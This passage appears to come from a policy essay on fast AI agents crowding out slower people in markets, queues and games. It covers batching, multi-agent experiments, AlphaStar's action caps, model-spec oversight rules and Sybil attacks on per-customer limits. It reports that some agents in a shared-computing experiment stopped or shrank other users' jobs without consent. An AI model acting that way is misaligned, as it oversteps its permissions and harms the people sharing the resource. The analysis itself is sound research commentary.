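A market operator therefore can't tell from the batch rule alone whether slow traders are safe or how much they gain. Both depend on how aggressively the agents trade when they go first, which could change with the next model. Developers already train some models directly on trading profits, which could make them more aggressive.

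The result isn't a good argument against batching, though. Taking the two averages at face value, batching costs slow traders 0.83 when agents are moderate and gains them 12.6 when agents are aggressive, so it would leave them better off on average if the chance of aggressive agents were above about 6%. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different numbers of worlds, but it favors keeping the rule and measuring slow traders' profits directly.

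### One agent each, or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied newer models in four settings where people share something scarce. They compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could exchange messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
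|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Friends sharing a food order or booking | Final order honors one user's particular request | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate |

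The experiment never varied speed, so these gaps don't show what happens when one agent is faster than another. In the computing and clinic settings, agents took turns on a simulated clock. In the release setting, the turn order changed randomly every round. Some teams also received an instruction labeled "defer", but it was to follow a team leader, which is obedience rather than deference in the sense used here.

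Two of the settings still provide evidence about giving way. The release queue was first come, first served, and not every change could get through before the deadline. In one scenario, a fix for a security hole competed with a change to how links were displayed. When each change had its own agent, the order in which changes merged matched their importance in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% under a single agent. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the maximum value in that scenario, but 97% once the agents knew the release manager's priorities, so they had been able to give way but hadn't known which changes should go first.

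The shared orders ran in real time, and the first agent to check out ended the process. In at least 94% of completed team orders, a user's request (for only a side dish, for example) had been sent to the agent that checked out, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47% to 67%. Messages waited until the agent finished what it was doing, by which time it had often placed the order.

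Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its waiting messages. The request survived in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns with the block, compared with 46% of those without any change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only one designated agent check out made almost no difference. Unlike a speed bump, the block lasts only while messages are unread, so it adds no delay when none are waiting.

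Agents can also hold back too much, since holding back helps only if somebody else uses the opportunity. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and larger teams wasted more of the budget.

### Separating the rules from the habits

Speed gives no advantage by itself, but it helps when the rules or other participants' habits reward it. In a deception game called *Four Bridges* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra typically took 2.4 seconds per turn and got 13 turns, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and got four. Yet the fastest model ended up in the losing room in 33% of the games where it lacked key information, compared with 25% for the second fastest and 39% for the slowest.

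Some effects arise without agents having any particular habit. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* simulated 100 workers who made choices at random. When workers could hold many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a much larger share of the work, especially if all jobs needed the same skill. With 64 kinds of job instead of one, a standard measure of inequality (0 means equal shares, 1 means one worker gets everything) fell from 0.70 to 0.24. Since the workers chose at random in both cases, the difference must come from the market's structure.

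Other effects differ between models under identical rules. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. First-proposal bias also comes mainly from the agents' habits, because Magentic lets them wait, although delivering offers one at a time makes the bias easier to act on.

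Rules can limit the effects of agents' habits without changing the habits themselves. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents with the same preferences all chose one carrier on the first day. A limit on each carrier's capacity spread the work within days. The batch rule similarly limits what agents gain from going first, but how much it helps slow traders depends on how much the agents would otherwise have taken. Unlike better training, which helps only with the models that receive it, a rule covers every agent in the market.

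### What is missing without people

The simulations are good for showing that a mechanism can work and what it depends on, but they are poor guides to how large the effect would be in a real market. Chen and colleagues chose all their parameters themselves and say that their results indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

The slow traders in these experiments also never learn. A person who kept losing to faster agents might stop trading, wait for a quieter moment or get an agent too. Businesses in Magentic couldn't learn to reply faster either, so the predicted race for speed is inferred from incentives, not observed in the simulation. The prediction is credible because trading firms have raced for speed in this way. Bansal and colleagues also didn't give people the same choice of offers, so it is unclear whether agents are hastier than people, who often accept the first option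 that is good enough.

Real customers are harder to represent than invented ones. Magentic's agents received a written list of what each customer wanted. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which agents swapped books for 201 real people. Participants scored 0.55 on a scale based on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and 85% of the shortfall came from the agents' imprecise picture of what people wanted. A buying agent that waits for every offer can still choose badly if its picture of what the customer wants is imprecise.

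People may not notice that they are losing, either. In another Anthropic experiment, a weaker Claude model sold a bike for $38 and a stronger one sold the same bike for $65, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A market that relied on complaints to detect unfair treatment could miss such differences.

The simulated steps don't correspond to the time a person would need, so they are no basis for deciding how long a batch should last. In an example from outside AI, the US food bank network Feeding America allocates donated food through sealed bids once a day, which lets food banks compete even if they have no staff to watch an auction.

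## Limits built into the agents themselves

Batching and similar rules restrict agents from outside, but a developer can also limit the agent itself. Some early examples come from programs that play video games. Their developers wanted to show that a machine could outthink people, and winning by clicking faster would have been little evidence of that.

### AlphaStar's modest average

AlphaStar, an agent from Google's DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build bases and command armies without taking turns. Professionals make more than 300 actions (clicks or key commands) a minute, according to Scientific American. AlphaStar won ten games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, before losing a live match in January 2019.

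AlphaStar averaged 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals MaNa (390) and TLO (678), and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. Many observers still thought it had won through speed and accuracy that no person could match. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers them mostly right but warns that raw action counts are a poor way to compare a program with people.

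The average action rate covers a whole game, including long quiet stretches. A reader's comment on *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* summarizes an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who argued that AlphaStar could act two or three times as fast in a fight as the world's fastest player. It could attack uphill through a narrow passage with badly chosen units and still win. A forum user in *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* (2019) put AlphaStar's peak at 1,500 actions a minute and blamed DeepMind for not limiting it.

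AlphaStar could average 280 actions per minute over a game and still peak at 1,500. A ten-minute game at that average contains 2,800 actions. If AlphaStar made 750 of them in one 30-second battle, a rate of 1,500 a minute, it needed only about 216 a minute for the rest of the game.

Counts for people can mislead in the opposite direction, because players often click the same command several times. Earlier versions of AlphaStar also had an advantage unrelated to speed, because they could zoom out to view more of the map than their opponents. The version that lost the live match could not, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, but one game is too little to show how much of the earlier success came from the wider view.

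### A cap on bursts

For a later version of AlphaStar, DeepMind tightened the limits on how often it could act, with advice from Dario Wünsch, known as TLO. The new version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, the researcher Oriol Vinyals said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. Duplicate actions did not count, according to DVHardware, and AlphaStar could view only as much of the map as a person could. It still reached Grandmaster, the top league, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that October.

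The cap of 22 actions in five seconds allowed 264 a minute, only slightly below the old average of 280. It hardly reduced how much AlphaStar could do over a whole game, but in a 30-second battle it allowed at most 132 different actions instead of 750.

AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions per five seconds still allowed short bursts. The agent could use all 22 in one second, a rate of 1,320 a minute, and then do nothing for four. Preventing this would take another cap over a shorter period. The period has to match the harm. Five seconds is reasonable for a battle that lasts half a minute, but the 390-order rule for options traders uses a monthly average, which can miss a whole day of frantic trading.

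A cap on actions does not limit how soon an agent responds. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A typical person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. The difference may not matter much in a long game, but it would in a first-come, first-served queue. If the agent's lead averages 33 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds across races, the agent wins about four races in five.

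In a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player called the debate over AlphaStar's speed misguided, because skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very quickly. This is a fair objection to slowing an agent down in a contest meant to reward quick thinking, but it has little force in a queue for a flat or a court hearing, where the purpose is not to find the fastest applicant.

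### What developers ask of their agents

DeepMind had a good reason to limit AlphaStar, because the limits made its victories more convincing. A company that sells agents to run people's errands has less to gain from slowing them down. Such companies now publish model specs, which describe how they want their models to behave. The companies have little independent guidance on writing these specs, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

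Some of the rules in these documents keep an agent's work under human control. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent must stop until somebody approves a new scope. It may start sub-agents only if its instructions explicitly allow them, and these must obey the same limits and orders to stop.

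The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude models to comply when Anthropic genuinely wants them to pause, even if they disagree. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026.

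These rules may slow an agent down, because an agent that can't start sub-agents will usually submit less. But they protect other people only as a side effect, since an obedient agent can still take every flat in the city for its owner.

Other rules concern people who have no authority over the agent. OpenAI's 2025 version asked models to prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to non-users as well as users. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and changing external documents, but not using up a reviewer's time or taking someone's place in a queue. OpenAI also suggested recording an agent's permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost, but did not suggest a field for how many items the agent may send to outsiders. A user could add such a limit in the free-text field, but few users have a reason to.

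In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorize. The change could matter for deference, because the user is the one who gains when an agent disrupts others.

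The same revision made "care" one of five core values. Care includes attending to the people an action affects and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Waiting one's turn is such a norm in many places, but no settled norm yet covers how many landlords an agent may contact in an hour, so a model would have to use its own judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover as one aim of the revision.

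Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. They also want it to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return. This guidance concerns parties to a conversation, such as a landlord discussing the rent with Claude. It fits less well for a rival flat-hunter who never hears from Claude. The rival would have to rely on Askell and colleagues' more general hope that Claude will care about the world.

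Waiting can also harm the person the agent works for, as when a family loses a flat because its agent held back. Askell and colleagues treat excessive caution as a real harm. They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, though they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. That advantage matters for deference, because outsiders can count 22 actions in five seconds but can't easily check whether an agent has been considerate.

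### If only one firm waits

Two firms, A and B, run agents that compete every day for an opportunity worth $100. If both agents wait, each is equally likely to get it, so each firm earns $50 a day on average. Racing costs a firm $30 a day in equipment and computing. If only one agent races, it always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The table shows each firm's average daily profit.

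| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A $50, B $50 | A $0, B $70 |
| **A races** | A $70, B $0 | A $20, B $20 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn $20 each, although each would earn $50 if both waited. If only A's developer makes its agent wait, A's profit falls from $20 to zero, B's rises from $20 to $70, and nobody slower than B benefits.

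The firms might still learn to wait if they met often enough. Suppose each firm waits until the other races, then races every day after that. Racing today earns an extra $20 but costs $30 on every later day. Waiting pays if there is always at least a 40% chance that the firms will compete again the next day. But this works only if each firm can see that the other has raced. In the London stock market study, a handful of firms won most of the races, and they kept racing even though they were few enough to monitor one another.

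An institution can change the result by making racing unprofitable. A penalty of more than $20 would be enough if the institution caught every race, but it would have to exceed $200 if the institution caught one in ten. Batching is often simpler because it removes most of the gain from arriving first, so the institution doesn't need to catch anyone.

Even an agreement between the firms might not protect slower people. If both agents waited, people would win some of the opportunities too. If people took $40 of the $100, each firm would earn $30, still more than the $20 it gets from racing. But if people took more than $60, each firm would earn less than $20 and have no reason to agree. An institution that wants people to get that much has to make the agents wait itself.

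A developer can sometimes impose a wait that the institution would otherwise have to require. If firms A and B use the same model, and its developer builds in a wait that customers can't switch off, neither firm loses to the other by waiting. The pressure to act faster returns if customers can switch the wait off, or if one firm moves to a model without it. Even a fixed limit therefore works only while the alternatives are worse or have the same limit.

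### When restraint costs little

The problem is much easier when an agent's speed burdens reviewers without taking anything from a rival. Suppose A's agent finds 10 serious bugs and 20 trivial ones in an open-source program. Reporting the serious bugs is worth $1,000 to A in reputation, and reporting the trivial ones is worth $10. Each trivial report takes a maintainer 20 minutes, so all 20 take nearly seven hours. A would give up $10 by not reporting the trivial bugs and would save the maintainers those hours, whether or not B did the same.

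In a case like this, a developer can do some good by showing restraint on its own, without waiting for an industry agreement. For example, Anthropic has promised to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many security reports. That promise would be harder to keep if a project paid a bounty only to the first person to report each flaw, because somebody else might claim the money while Anthropic waited.

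As with security reports, one sender's restraint may not be enough when many senders share a queue. If it isn't, the maintainers need their own cap.

### One operator, many names

Caps are easy to evade if one operator can pose as many people. If a ticket seller allows four tickets per customer, an operator with 200 accounts can buy 800. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Building the limit into each agent fails for the same reason. Two hundred copies of an agent could each buy four tickets without any of them exceeding its limit. The copies need a shared count, so somebody has to know they belong to the same operator. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 version tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation. That should discourage an agent from asking another to buy a fifth ticket, but it does little if the operator starts all 200 agents separately.

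The company that hosts a model is well placed to keep the count, because it knows which customer is running each agent. It could notice that one customer's agents had approached the same ticket seller 200 times. But it would have to track where its customers send their agents, and many customers would dislike that. It also couldn't count agents that operators run on their own computers with a downloadable model.

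### Linking agents to a responsible person

The simplest form of identification is a label stating that a visitor is an agent. This helps with reserved tasks, but even accurate labels don't show that 200 agents have the same operator. A cryptographic signature, like those used for crawlers, can prove which company an agent comes from. But if that company has a million customers, a limit on the company restricts every customer because of one customer's behavior.

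To limit each customer, the ticket seller has to be able to tell which agents work for the same customer. The company could add a customer code to every request, so that all 200 agents carry the same code and share one allowance of four tickets. The ticket seller wouldn't need to know the customer's name. If something went wrong, it could report the code to the company, which could warn the customer, close the account or, with a court order, identify the person. An operator could still get ten allowances by opening accounts with ten companies.

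Personhood credentials are meant to close that gap. A government office or another trusted body checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and issues one credential. The credential contains a secret number, which the person's device combines with a website's name to produce a code for that website. The code never changes, so the site can count everything the person and their agents do there. Another site receives a different code, and the two sites can't tell from the codes that they have the same visitor.

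This protects privacy but also hides some of the behavior that institutions want to limit. If the projects that received the Kai Gritun agent's pull requests had each run their own website and seen a different code, none could have known how many the agent had sent in total. GitHub could count them all, but only because it can track a user across projects.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. If renting one costs $20, an operator would pay nearly $4,000 for 199 extra identities, compared with almost nothing for 199 email addresses. That price would stop someone who wants to submit trivial bug reports but perhaps not someone reselling 800 concert tickets. People without the right documents might be unable to get a credential, and the issuer could shut others out by refusing them one.

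Some people have good reasons not to identify themselves. An employee may want to correct a Wikipedia article about their employer, and a researcher may fear a lawsuit from the company whose security flaw they have found. Even if a code hides their name from the website, whoever issued the code still has a record that a court could demand or a thief could steal.

An institution can accept anonymous submissions and require identification only from those who want to submit a lot. But small anonymous allowances are still open to Sybil attacks. Suppose a desk that can review 10 items a day reserves two places for anonymous submissions and fills them by lottery. If one operator sends 99 items under invented names and one real person sends a single item, that person has a 2% chance of a review that day. The operator can't delay anyone who has identified themselves, but has almost shut out the people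 the two places were for.

Requiring identification therefore does more harm in some institutions than in others. Courts and stockbrokers already know who their users are, so linking agents to those people reveals little new. Wikipedia and open-source projects have always accepted help from strangers, and would lose some of that help if they required identification. They have more reason to use limits that don't depend on identity, such as slowing all new accounts or temporarily closing to submissions, even though these also hold back people who have done nothing wrong.
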